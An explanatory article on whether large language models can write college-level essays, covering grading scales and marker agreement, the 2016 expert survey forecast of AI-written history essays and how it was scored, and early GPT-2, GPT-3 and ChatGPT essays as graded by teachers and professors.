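# Can large language models write college-level essays, and does it matter as a measure of AI progress?

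## What a college essay asks for, how it is graded and how a model writes one

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. Such programs can write the kind of essays that universities set. Students have used them widely since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first to reach a mass public. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite 2025 survey figures in which 92% of British undergraduates were using generative AI and 88% had used it to prepare assessed work.

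Essays by language models now often earn good marks, and people disagree about what the marks mean. Some call this a milestone in AI, because universities have long used essays to test whether students understand a subject. Others reply that the task was always formulaic, that the exam was the wrong test, or that the graders were lenient. Much of this dispute depends on facts about essays, grades and the programs.

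### Exam essays, take-home answers and term papers

A college essay is an argument in prose on a set question. In *What's the Point of a College Essay?*, Haslett puts a claim, which teachers also call the thesis, at its centre. The writer supports the claim with evidence and reasoning, and answers the objections that a well-informed reader would raise. Haslett, a retired statistics professor who advises student writers at Trinity College Dublin, gives a small example from a lab report. A biochemistry student reported a correlation of 0.230607 because her spreadsheet displayed all those digits. Her friend reported 0.21 and remarked that the figure was low. The friend got the better grade for that part because the remark showed judgement, which counted for more than the extra decimal places.

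In a timed exam essay, the student writes from memory, often in under an hour, and examiners expect few references. Even so, *Exam Essay Questions*, a guide from the Strathclyde Institute of Pharmacy and Biomedical Sciences, says recall earns some marks but puts more weight on a logical series of steps that leads to a well-founded conclusion.

Students write a take-home answer to the same sort of question over hours or days, and they can use books and the internet. Memory hardly matters, and the university has to trust that they did the writing themselves.

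A researched term paper takes weeks, and the student has to find the sources, decide which to believe and cite each one. Under the University of Warwick's criteria, a first-class essay engages critically with secondary reading (what scholars have written), handles primary material (the texts or documents under study) creatively, and goes beyond the lectures and seminars.

These differences matter more for a language model than for a student. A closed-book exam suits a model trained on much of the web, but a term paper requires particular documents that a model on its own cannot open.

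### Rubrics, degree classes and letter grades

Graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria and points. Some rubrics add up points for separate criteria. In AP English Language, an exam through which American secondary-school students can earn college credit, each essay can earn up to six points: one for the thesis, up to four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. British universities more often describe whole levels of quality and let the marker decide how much each criterion counts. Under the University of Plymouth's *Marking Criteria* for psychology, a well-organised and generally accurate essay can get an upper-second mark despite some flaws in its argument, and a highly original exam answer can get a first despite omissions.

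British universities mark essays from 0 to 100 and group the marks into the same classes they use for whole degrees. The descriptions below are condensed from those of the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, as reproduced in the University of Westminster's *Outcome classification descriptions*.

| Class | Mark | Knowledge and understanding |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70–100 | Exceptional, and beyond what the course taught |
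| Upper second (2:1) | 60–69 | Broad and deep, with clear critical insight |
| Lower second (2:2) | 50–59 | Sound, but sometimes more descriptive than critical |
| Third | 40–49 | Enough to deal with terms, facts and concepts |
| Fail | 0–39 | Inadequate, with deficiencies in key areas |

Few essays reach the top of this scale. In *Marking criteria*, a university's guide to marking exam essays, a mark of 92 already means the work exceeds the best a marker could reasonably expect under exam conditions.

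TIMSS and PIRLS's *Monitoring Student Progress in Mathematics and Science* explains that the United States has no nationally mandated grading system, and that institutions or individual teachers choose their own. Most use letters. College Board's *How to Convert (Calculate) Your GPA to a 4.0 Scale* gives a common conversion from letter grades to points, with plus and minus grades within each letter band.

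| Letter | Percentage | Grade points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90–100 | 3.7–4.0 |
| B | 80–89 | 2.7–3.3 |
| C | 70–79 | 1.7–2.3 |
| D | 65–69 | 1.0–1.3 |
| F or E | below 65 | 0 |

Many colleges set the cutoff for failure at 60 instead. A student's grade point average, or GPA, is the mean of the points across courses. Some teachers, especially in law schools, grade on a curve, so a student's rank in the class determines the letter grade.

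A mark of 72 is a first in Britain and a C− in much of America. The meaning of a letter grade also changes over time. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *The Grading System* defines a plain A as full mastery together with "extraordinary distinction". Yet by the spring of 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, 60.2% of final grades at Harvard College were plain A's, up from 24% in 2005. A report that a model got an A should therefore also state how many of the students did.

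### How far graders agree

In blind grading, the grader does not know who or what wrote the text. British universities commonly replace names with candidate numbers to prevent favouritism. In a test of AI, blind grading also prevents prejudice for or against machines, but it does not make two graders more likely to agree.

Two markers often disagree about the same essay. Corsi and colleagues collect older British figures on the correlation between two markers' marks for the same work, where 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory psychology units and from 0.47 to 0.72 in blind paired marking of exam answers. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and each marker's marks have a standard deviation of 8, which is within the range that Corsi and colleagues found at three universities.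 The gap between the two markers' marks then has a standard deviation of 8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)), or about 7 marks. Roughly a third of essays would get marks more than 7 apart, on a scale where most classes are 10 marks wide.

Other studies have also found that markers disagree. Times Higher Education's *Marking under fire as essay grades are exposed as 'a lottery'* (2002) reported on a study in which only half of the tutors agreed on a mark for an essay. *Report Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments* found poor agreement between first and second markers, though agreement was closer in a statistical model of the ability behind the marks than in the raw marks.

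Universities respond by having a second marker read some essays, mostly those where a different mark could change the outcome. On postgraduate law papers at the University of Oxford, two markers read at least six scripts or 20% of them, whichever is more. Both also read every script with a first mark of 63, 64, 68, 69 or below 60, and then meet to agree on one mark.

A single grade is therefore weak evidence of an essay's quality, whether a person or a program wrote it. An average over many essays and several graders is much stronger evidence, as long as the graders do not all make the same mistake.

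### How a language model produces an essay

Developers split a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run it through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, many facts and the conventions of particular genres, including the student essay.

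To write, the program computes the probabilities for the first token after the question, picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and starts again. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the successive tokens, the probability of a whole essay is a product:

P(essay | question) = P(*w*₁ | question) × P(*w*₂ | question, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | question, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

Every factor depends on all the text so far, which is how the paragraphs cohere. But the procedure only moves forward, so it can't go back to repair the introduction, and it doesn't guarantee that the program has worked out a conclusion before it writes the opening.

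A model with this training alone may well respond to an exam question with more exam questions, because such questions came in lists in its training text. Instruction training corrects this. People write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The resulting model keeps to the question and the requested form. ChatGPT was trained this way.

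Models still invented references. A model that can't look up sources writes a citation the way it writes everything else, by putting together a likely surname, journal and year, so the article may not exist. Arguments also tended to be thin, for a related reason. The model had to write its thesis before it had tried any other.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reinforce the steps that lead to correct results. When given an essay question, a model can use those steps to try out several theses, list objections and drop a weak example before it writes the essay. This helps it avoid contradicting itself or drawing conclusions that its evidence doesn't support.

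Web search makes made-up references much rarer. The program sends queries to a search engine and adds the text of the pages it finds to the prompt, so each new word depends on real documents as well as on training. The essay can still have a subtler fault, citing a real article for something the article does not contain.

Most recently, models have begun to work as agents. An agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this for minutes or hours. Google released a "deep research" tool of this type in December 2024, and OpenAI released one in February 2025. An agent can read dozens of sources, take notes, write a draft, check the citations one by one and rewrite the introduction at the end. This made term papers feasible and added the revision that plain prediction lacks. An essay that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 and one that an agent writes in 2026 come from quite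 different processes, though people call both "AI-written".

### One question, marked

Haslett describes a second-year English student who noticed that *Black Beauty* (1877) and *The War of the Worlds* (1897) both feature non-human intelligence, and attributed this to the impact of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). An examiner could turn this remark into a question by asking how far late Victorian fiction shows Darwin's influence.

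An essay that barely passes (a third in the British system) would state roughly what Darwin proposed, summarise the two plots correctly and assert that Darwin influenced both. A good essay (a 2:1) would argue for that influence. It might point out that Anna Sewell's narrator is a horse, and that H. G. Wells opens by comparing humans watched by Martians to tiny creatures under a microscope. It would also weigh at least one other explanation.

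A top answer would probably divide the student's claim into two parts. Wells had studied biology under T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, and the plot of his novel depends on natural selection. Bacteria kill the Martians but not the humans, whose ancestors evolved resistance as the more vulnerable died. Sewell's horse pleads against cruel drivers and painful harness, a cause that British reformers had taken up decades before 1859. This suggests that a plot that depends on natural selection is much better evidence of Darwin's influence than a talking animal is. Haslett notes that the more challenging claim is harder to argue but brings the greater reward.

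A fluent but shallow answer might open with a polished paragraph on an age of upheaval, give each novel its own section, say that Darwin's ideas "resonate" in both and conclude that the relationship was complex. If the examiner had supplied extracts, as AP English does in its first question, the essay would earn the thesis point because it takes a position. Under College Board's *AP English Language and Composition 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025), it would get one of the four evidence points if it summarised the extracts without explaining how they support the argument. Under College Board's *AP English Language Scoring Rubric, Free-Response Question 1-3*, it could get three if the commentary were well developed in places and only occasionally lapsed into summary. The closing remark about complexity would earn nothing, because College Board's *AP English Language and Composition Scoring Rubrics*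 (2019) rule out the sophistication point for a mere phrase.

A shallow essay would score between two and four out of six. The average student in 2025 scored 3.45 on that question, according to College Board's *AP English Language and Composition Scoring Statistics* (2025), so a shallow essay that scores four beats the average. A British marker would probably give it a 2:2, the class whose criteria allow for more description than criticism. Under the University of Birmingham's *Expectations for examination answers*, answers that regurgitate reading get low marks and those that take intellectual risks get high ones. In practice, graders may mark differently when the prose is smooth and they have many essays to get through.

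### From a mark to a claim about AI

To get from "a model's essay received a good grade" to "AI has advanced", one has to answer three questions.

Whether the text earns the grade depends on whether competent graders would give it the same mark without knowing who wrote it, on how many essays they read, and on how much a person helped by choosing the best of several drafts or fixing the references.

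Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. An essay grade is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for that ability. It works tolerably well for students, because those who write clearly about Darwin have usually done some reading and understood some of it. But a language model might write clear prose without understanding the subject, and a rubric designed for students doesn't check for that.

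A program might argue well on paper and still show little about progress in AI generally, if essays happen to be easy for text prediction. The skill is stronger evidence of progress if earlier programs failed at the task, informed people expected them to keep failing, and the same systems also improved at other work. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because people tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

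## The 2016 forecast of AI-written history essays

Hindsight distorts less when someone has written the standard down beforehand. Katja Grace and colleagues did this for machine-written essays in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. In May and June of that year they asked machine learning researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two of the field's leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied, according to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

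One task in the survey was to write a school history essay that would earn "high grades" and get past "plagiarism detectors". A sample question was "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" This standard is below college level. A program could meet it with accurate, well-organised knowledge and still lack the critical reading that is first required at university.

Respondents estimated when the task would become feasible. The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Grace ran at the research group AI Impacts, defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. To keep the questionnaire short, each person saw only four of the 32 tasks, drawn at random. The essay forecast therefore comes from 42 people, compared with the survey's headline figure of 352.

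In 2016, the combined forecast of those 42 specialists gave AI an even chance of writing a good school essay within 9.6 years. The equivalent figures were 3.6 years for winning the World Series of Poker, 5.6 for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant, 8.4 for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, 33 for writing a *New York Times* best-seller and more than 40 for producing publishable mathematics. The specialists expected robots to fold laundry years before programs could write the essay, which counts against the claim that the essay is an obviously easy target for AI.

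### Two dates from the same survey

In the abstract of their paper, Grace and colleagues give 2026 as the forecast date for AI-written high-school essays. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, gives the date as 2023 and calls the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling". Both dates come from the same 42 people's answers, and they differ because of how Grace's team asked the question.

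Some respondents estimated how many years it would take until the task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, a format the researchers call "fixed probabilities". For the essay, the median answers were 2, 7 and 15 years. Counting seven years from 2016 gives 2023, which is Alexander's figure.

The rest answered in the "fixed years" format, estimating how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median answers were 25%, 50% and 90%, which implies a 50% chance by 2036.

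Someone with settled beliefs about the matter would give matching answers in either format. These groups differed by 13 years.

The date in the abstract comes from merging them. For each respondent, the team took the three answers as points on a curve F(t), the probability that the task will be feasible within t years. They fitted a gamma distribution to the points by least squares, which means choosing the curve with the smallest total of squared gaps between it and the points. Then they averaged everyone's curves:

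F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₄₂(t)] / 42

The forecast is the time at which this average reaches 0.5. For the essay, that is 9.6 years after mid-2016, or about the start of 2026.

A rough calculation with the medians shows why the published forecast was 2026. A gamma curve through 2, 7 and 15 years gives a chance of about 70% within ten years. The people who supplied probabilities put the ten-year chance at 25%. The average of the two is about 47%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% shortly after ten years. The published date therefore comes from averaging two sets of answers, and it may not match what any of the 42 respondents believed.

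Other questions in the survey produced similar gaps. When asked for a date, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task in 40 years. When asked for the probability at 40 years, the median respondent said 30%. AI Impacts says that people consistently forecast later dates when they have to give probabilities, but a subsequent check of ten tasks found this effect in only five. Three showed no difference, and two showed the opposite effect.

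Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecasts even more than changing the question's format did. The combined forecast was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply, although the two events are nearly the same.

Alexander suspects that many respondents made up an answer on the spot because they had never thought about the question in those terms. That would explain why small changes of wording moved the answers so much. It would also mean the 2023 date deserves less praise. About half of a small group got the year exactly right, on one reading of when the event happened, while the other half's answers implied a date more than a decade off. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which question format gives better forecasts, so they had no reason in 2016 to prefer the answers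 that later looked good.

### The same question in 2022 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost all the questions unchanged, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It received 738 responses and closed on 3 August, less than four months before the release of ChatGPT. Alexander reports a median date of 2025 for the essay, two years later than in the 2016 survey, even though AI was by then close to writing one.

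Alexander's explanation for the general pattern is that people may answer "about six years" to signal that a problem is hard but not hopeless, in which case they would give the same answer whenever anyone asked. They would look prescient if the ability arrived six years after the first survey and foolish if it arrived six months after the second. Across all 32 tasks, the typical predicted date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, about half the shift expected if respondents had always given the same number of years. For the essay, the predicted date moved only two years, from 2023 to 2025, so respondents had noticed some of the progress in between.

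The forecasters still expected AI-written history essays to take longer than they did. Because the definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to get the task done, a good answer in the summer of 2022 would have been close to zero years.

The third survey ran in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release and seven months after GPT-4's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 responses, with about 250 estimates for each task. The essay item kept its 2016 wording, including the whaling question. The team had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but this changed the essay forecast by only about half a year.

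A chart shows the essay's new date but doesn't print the number. The essay is the second-earliest of 39 tasks, just after simple Python code. Building a payment website comes later, and respondents gave that at least an even chance by 2028. The essay's date must therefore fall between late 2023 and 2028, probably closer to 2023. Among people who supplied dates, the essay forecast was 1.24 years earlier than in 2022. The confidence interval runs from 0.22 years later to 2.69 years earlier, so the shift could be due to chance.

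| Survey | Form of the answers | Even chance of a high-grade essay |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Dates for given probabilities | 2023 |
| 2016 | Probabilities for given dates | 2036 |
| 2016 | Both, averaged | 2026 |
| 2022 | Median reported by Alexander | 2025 |
| 2023 | Both, averaged | Between late 2023 and 2028 |

Oddly, researchers in October 2023 still put the essay in the future. Perhaps some of them thought GPT-4's essays were not good enough, but the survey is poor evidence for that. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the same paper that they kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. Respondents had misjudged such tasks before. In 2022 they expected AI to play poker at World Series level by 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. People asked when something will happen may assume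 that it hasn't happened yet.

### Had any program met the standard by February 2023?

In February 2023 a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities graded the 2016 forecasts in a forum post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. The researcher judged whether an AI had publicly done each of the 32 tasks. The eventual tally was ten successes and 22 failures, and the essay was one of the failures.

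A commenter objected that Bing's chatbot was getting middling grades in some undergraduate courses and that school teachers were receiving suspiciously good work. The scorer replied that if ChatGPT could get high marks for a whole essay, someone would have submitted one and said so publicly by then. The examples that had turned up were weaker. Someone had assembled a university social policy essay from selected paragraphs and got 53, a lower second on the British scale. A high-school teacher had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less. The Guardian had reported that academics were getting full-mark exam answers from ChatGPT, but named no source.

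The New York Times reported on Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor at Northern Michigan University who was grading essays for a course on world religions when he read what he considered easily "the best paper in the class". It was about the morality of burqa bans, and Aumann praised its clean paragraphs, fitting examples and rigorous arguments. The quality made him suspicious. He confronted the student, who confessed to using ChatGPT. According to the newspaper, the program had written the paper.

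The scorer thought this was not good enough either, because the student had probably done some of the work. That doubt is fair, since nobody published the drafts or the prompts. The case is also weak evidence of how good a typical ChatGPT essay was, because one that got a C would have given the professor no reason to investigate and the newspaper no story. But Aumann formed his opinion while reading the essay as a student's work, and he applied a college standard, which is higher than the survey's. The case is decent evidence that ChatGPT, perhaps with help, could sometimes produce an essay that earned a high grade.

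Someone in the discussion also tried the survey's question on ChatGPT, telling it to answer as the highest-scoring student in a high-school history class and write its best 1,200 words on whaling and the industrial revolution. A friend who taught history gave the essay 5 out of 9 on the scale for British pupils aged 14 to 16, and said it might be worth a 6. A 5 is a strong pass, two grades below a 7, which corresponds to the old grade A.

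The essay had fewer than 500 words, with an introduction, a paragraph each on lamp oil, technology, trade, consumer goods and the harm to whales, and a conclusion that the environmental damage "cannot be overlooked". The teacher thought the grammar and structure were excellent but wanted more critical back-and-forth and more specifics, such as important people or companies. Her criticism was fair, since the essay names no whaler, firm or port. It opens by claiming that whaling supplied energy essential to the era's machinery but never mentions coal or steam, so it cannot show how much whale oil mattered by comparison. It also omits whale oil's use as a lubricant, which would have been its best link to the machines.

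This was a weak test of the milestone, though, because it used one essay from one prompt, marked by one teacher who admitted that she did not know the topic. The usual disagreement between markers could have moved the grade up or down by a point or more. The result is better evidence about ChatGPT's ordinary style than about what a well-resourced lab could have achieved in a year.

By the time the mark came back, the participants considered it moot. GPT-4 had appeared, and the scorer thought it met the criterion, though he or she had not looked into it in depth. The verdict in the post stayed the same because the rules counted only what labs had shown publicly by February 2023. But the scorer also accepted that GPT-4's abilities seemed fully developed by that month. This points to a different verdict under the survey's definition, which depends on what a leading lab could do, because a lab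 that already has the program can write the essay within a year.

The item was clearer than most predictions about AI, but people still disagreed about it just as the ability arrived. The survey specified the subject, the level of schooling and a sample question, but not whether a B counts as a high grade, how many essays a program must write, whether someone may pick the best of several drafts, or who marks the essays. The term "plagiarism detectors" also became ambiguous. In 2016 it meant software that looks for copied passages, and newly generated text usually passes that check. By the spring of 2023, companies were also selling software that tries to recognise AI writing, and an essay can pass one kind of check and fail the other.

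A stricter item might have required twenty unselected, unedited essays to earn an average grade of A from five teachers who did not know who had written them. That would have settled most of the argument, but someone would have had to run the test, and in early 2023 the participants were relying on news stories and a favour from a friend.

### What one verdict does to the forecasters' score

The scorer summed up the experts' performance with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. If *f* is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score over N events is:

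Brier score = [(*f*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*f*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / N

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25, because every squared difference is 0.5². Picking probabilities at random between 0 and 1 gives about 0.33 on average, because the average square of such a number is one third.

The scorer used only the answers from people who had supplied dates, and looked at what they expected after five and a half years. Six and a half years had passed, but the definition of "feasible" allows a year for the work. For the essay, the median answers were a 10% chance after two years and a 50% chance after seven. The scorer rounded down to the last probability reached instead of estimating a value in between, so the essay forecast was recorded as 10%.

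The squared error for the essay forecast is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, which is nearly perfect, if no program had met the standard, and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if one had. This difference of 0.80 changes the average over 32 tasks by 0.80 / 32 = 0.025.

For a single item, the essay has a large effect on the experts' overall score, which was 0.19 when the post first appeared. In reply to the objections, the scorer calculated that counting the essay as a success would make it 0.21. The published score did rise to 0.21 on 3 March, but only because the scorer had changed two other verdicts, both about computer games. Counting the essay as a success as well would make the score 0.24, based on the figures in the *Scoring forecasts* post, which is barely better than answering 50% to everything.

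The rounding causes much of this. A straight line between 10% at two years and 50% at seven gives 38% at five and a half. With that forecast, the essay contributes 0.14 if it failed and 0.38 if it succeeded, and the verdict changes the overall score by less than 0.01. The scorer acknowledged that rounding down was unfair to the experts. For the essay, it changed a forecast that the event had quite possibly happened into one that it almost certainly had not, which improved the experts' score because the scorer judged that it had not happened.

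The post concludes that the experts' timing was about right across all 32 tasks, and this holds whether or not the whaling essay is counted as a success. The scorer also tested what would have happened if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times sooner. With the essay counted as a success and the other original verdicts unchanged, these alternatives scored 0.28 and 0.27, worse than the 0.21 for the real forecasts.

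Alexander graded the list again later in 2023 and marked the essay as achieved that year. His table credits five other language tasks to ChatGPT in 2022, so he too seems to have thought that the essay needed more than ChatGPT. By his grading, the people who supplied dates in 2016 were exactly right.

The people who had supplied probabilities could not be graded at that point, because their first deadline, ten years after the survey, did not pass until mid-2026. If the milestone fell in 2023, as Alexander and the scorer came to think, this group's median forecast of 25% scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, worse than a coin flip. The curve through the other group's answers gave about 70% by the same deadline, which scores 0.09. The combined forecast, at just over 50%, scores about 0.24.

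## ChatGPT's first essays and the argument that the task was trivial

As ChatGPT spread in the winter of 2022 to 2023, many teachers argued that a good machine-written essay would mean very little, contrary to what people debating the 2016 forecasts had assumed. Some thought the assignment was so mechanical that a machine's success was no surprise, and others said the finished text had never been the purpose of the assignment. Many also noticed that the programs made up their evidence. Language models had been writing essays for almost four years by then, and the early attempts help in judging these arguments because they show how the models failed.

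### A homework answer from 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, in February 2019. The company had trained it only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included samples of GPT-2's writing, one of which was a reply to a homework assignment on the reasons for the US Civil War.

The essay starts by blaming slavery "on behalf of capitalism", turns to states' rights, calls that view misleading and then says "So let's try again." Its list of battlefields includes Gettysburg twice, once misspelled. It says Thomas Jefferson declared in 1791 that the Constitution was made for "a moral and religious people", but John Adams wrote that in a 1798 letter to Massachusetts militia officers, which appears in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of John Adams*. The essay comes closest to explaining the war in its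 last paragraph, which says the South felt left behind by the Industrial Revolution.

OpenAI needed five tries to get this text, and its researchers chose the published samples by hand. They estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics.

No teacher graded the essay, but readers commented on it under Scott Alexander's post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). One thought it would probably get a B in an ordinary high-school history class. That seems generous, since the essay never settles on a position and would have trouble earning even the thesis point in AP English. Another reader objected that the typical school essay is more coherent. A third took its resemblance to school essays to mean that "the median highschool essay is total garbage", not that the AI was any good, so people were already dismissing machine-written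 essays before the essays were competent.

### GPT-3 in front of professors

OpenAI followed with GPT-3 in 2020. The education website EduRef then paid a panel of professors to set assignments in four subjects and grade the anonymous answers. GPT-3 wrote some of the answers, and undergraduates and recent graduates wrote the rest. Nobody told the professors that any were machine-written. TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021) lists the grades.

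| Assignment | GPT-3 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| History essay on American exceptionalism | B− | B and C+ |
| Policy memo for a law class | B− | Three students, one of whom did better |
| Research methods paper on COVID-19 vaccines | C | B and D |
| Creative writing | F | Between A and D+ |

On the usual conversion to grade points, GPT-3's average is (2.7 + 2.7 + 2.0 + 0) / 4 = 1.85, a low C. Without the story, which received the 0, the average is about 2.5, between a C+ and a B−. EduRef's *AI can write a passing college paper in 20 minutes* reports that the professors' comments on human and machine papers were similar, though GPT-3's papers were shallower.

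This is better evidence than anything from 2019, because the graders were professionals who didn't know what they were reading. GPT-3 had help, though. It produced two papers for each of the three academic assignments, and the project manager, Sam Larson, used the more essay-like one. The other had usually just restated the question. EduRef also trimmed repetition, and Larson had to start the story with "Once upon a time". A student in a hurry could have done all of that, so the grades are still informative, but nearly half of GPT-3's raw answers to the academic questions were hardly essays.

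Mike Sharples of the Open University in Britain produced the essay that set off the wider argument. In the spring of 2022 he gave GPT-3 the opening words of a sentence claiming that "learning styles" are a problematic idea, and the program wrote the rest of the essay at the first attempt, except for the reference, which he had to request separately. Sharples described the essay's level loosely. *AI now writes essays* (2022) presented it as the work of a graduate student, while a longer journal version, *Automated Essay Writing* (2022), called the same text an undergraduate essay.

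The essay argues in a few paragraphs that people's ways of learning change with age and circumstances, citing a 1997 study by Dunn and Dunn in which students fell into different categories depending on how they were taught. Sharples thought it looked like mediocre to good student work, with correct sentences and a coherent argument. But when he checked the evidence, he found that the journal issue does not exist, and he could find no such study, which leaves the essay's conclusion unsupported.

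Other readers were fairly kind to the essay. A post on the education blog downes.ca described it as not very insightful but good enough to pass. Stephen Marche, a novelist who used to teach Shakespeare, quoted its first paragraph in *The College Essay Is Dead*, published in The Atlantic on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. Marche (2022) leaned towards a B+ and said the passage "reads like filler, but so do most student essays". His grade is weak evidence because he knew that a machine had written the text, and the paragraph he quoted stops before the invented study.

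### ChatGPT's first weeks

ChatGPT was free and simpler to use than GPT-3, so many more teachers tried it, and their reports conflicted. Kevin Bryan, an associate professor at the University of Toronto, tweeted that it was "frankly better than the average MBA" even on questions that combined several fields, and that teachers could no longer set take-home exams. The day after Marche's article appeared, Daniel Lametti responded to this kind of alarm in Slate, writing that the college essay "isn't doomed". O'Toole (2022) compared the two articles in *Disagreement about AI and education*.

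In *AI Can Save Writing by Killing "The College Essay"*, Steven Krause, who teaches university writing courses, describes asking ChatGPT twice for a 1,000-word college essay on insanity in *Hamlet*. He found both results impressive in a way, but they were far too short and sounded robotic, and he thought most instructors would suspect cheating. When he asked for a well-researched version, the program quoted the play but no scholarship.

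In February 2023, the ancient historian Bret Devereaux published *On ChatGPT* on his blog, ACOUP. He had asked ChatGPT for the causes of Roman military success in the third and second centuries BCE, and he counted 38 factual claims in its answer. Seven were correct, seven were badly distorted and 24 were wrong, and he would not have given the answer a C.

The essay fell far short of the one on burqa bans that Antony Aumann had thought was the best in his class that same winter. The difference in subject probably explains much of the gap. An essay on the morality of a ban can succeed with clear reasoning and apt examples, while an account of Rome's wars needs names, dates and institutions, which ChatGPT could not look up. Devereaux also knew that a machine had written the text and was looking for errors, though a blind grader with the same expertise in Roman history should have found most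 of them too.

### Was the essay already a formula?

Colm O'Shea, who teaches expository writing at New York University, found Marche's remark about filler deeply worrying. In Times Higher Education, he argued that schools had spent too long training students to converge on expected answers, and that many then arrive at university pleading for a template. In his view, ChatGPT suits this system well because it neatly summarizes what critics already agree on. He contrasted such summaries with the essays of Michel de Montaigne, who developed the form in the 16th century as a way to doubt what he thought he knew.

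John Warner, who taught first-year college writing for many years, has made this argument most fully. His book *Why They Can't Write* (2018) attacks the five-paragraph essay, the standard American school format of an introduction, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion. In *ChatGPT Can't Kill Anything Worth Preserving*, written within days of ChatGPT's release, he called the essays this teaching produces "writing-related simulations". They follow the rules well enough to satisfy a standardised test, but the student isn't trying to tell a reader anything. Warner used to ask new students whether they would accept a deal in which they all got an A but never met, wrote or learned anything. The first time, 60 to 65% said yes. Six or seven years later, 85% did. In *More Than Words* (2025), he concludes that AI can and should kill the student essay.

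The strongest version of this argument is about construct validity. If the student was only imitating an essay, a machine that earns the same grade has matched an imitation, and the grade doesn't show whether either of them understands the subject. One writing teacher's experiment for Inside Higher Ed is an example. The teacher gave ChatGPT a question from a college application form, and it wrote about its gratitude for a lift to the airport. When the teacher asked for 500 words, it kept the anecdote and added paragraphs about kindness. The structure and transitions were fine, but the essay bored its reader.

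The complaint about grades is fair, but anyone who concludes that the machine's success shows little about machines has to explain why no earlier program could do it. Schools had taught the formula for generations, and there was money in automating it. Sharples notes that essay mills, companies that sell assignments to order, charged up to £400 for twenty pages, and that 15.7% of students in one 2018 study admitted to having paid someone to write for them. A mill that could have replaced its writers with a program that filled in templates would surely have done so. Herman (2022), writing from the classroom in *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English*, notes that teenagers had long used study guides, modernised Shakespeare and YouTube to avoid the reading, but still had to write unless they plagiarised.

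The formula covers only a small part of the work. A writer who follows it puts a thesis in the introduction and gives each paragraph a point and some evidence. The writer still has to come up with a thesis about whaling, pick out the facts that support it, and connect them in sentences that follow from one another. GPT-2 had picked up the sound of a school essay, down to the rhetorical questions, and the Civil War is among the most written-about subjects in American history, but the program still couldn't stick to one claim for a page. Less than four years later ChatGPT usually could, though the assignment was no easier.

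A defender of the formula argument might say that the task is easy for any program with enough examples. Devereaux points out that hundreds of students have already answered most classroom questions, and he describes ChatGPT as putting their essays into a blender. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had found that GPT-2 did best on topics that came up often in its training text, and ChatGPT did badly on a question with fewer ready-made answers on the web. When Devereaux asked it how two scholarly books on Roman imperial strategy were related, it described both and wrote that they "intersect in some ways", although the second is an explicit rebuttal of the first, as the opening paragraph of a 1990 review makes clear.

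But GPT-2 had plenty of examples too, and the web had been full of student essays for years. The method was new. It could turn such examples into a usable answer to a question someone had just made up, even though no part of the program was designed for essays. People who saw a real advance emphasised this generality most. Bryan was impressed by the questions that crossed fields. Alexander had argued in 2019 that a program can't predict text about the Civil War well without some rudimentary model of the war. Sharples, who was no enthusiast, called GPT-3 a general-purpose language machine because it could also summarise, translate and write reviews.

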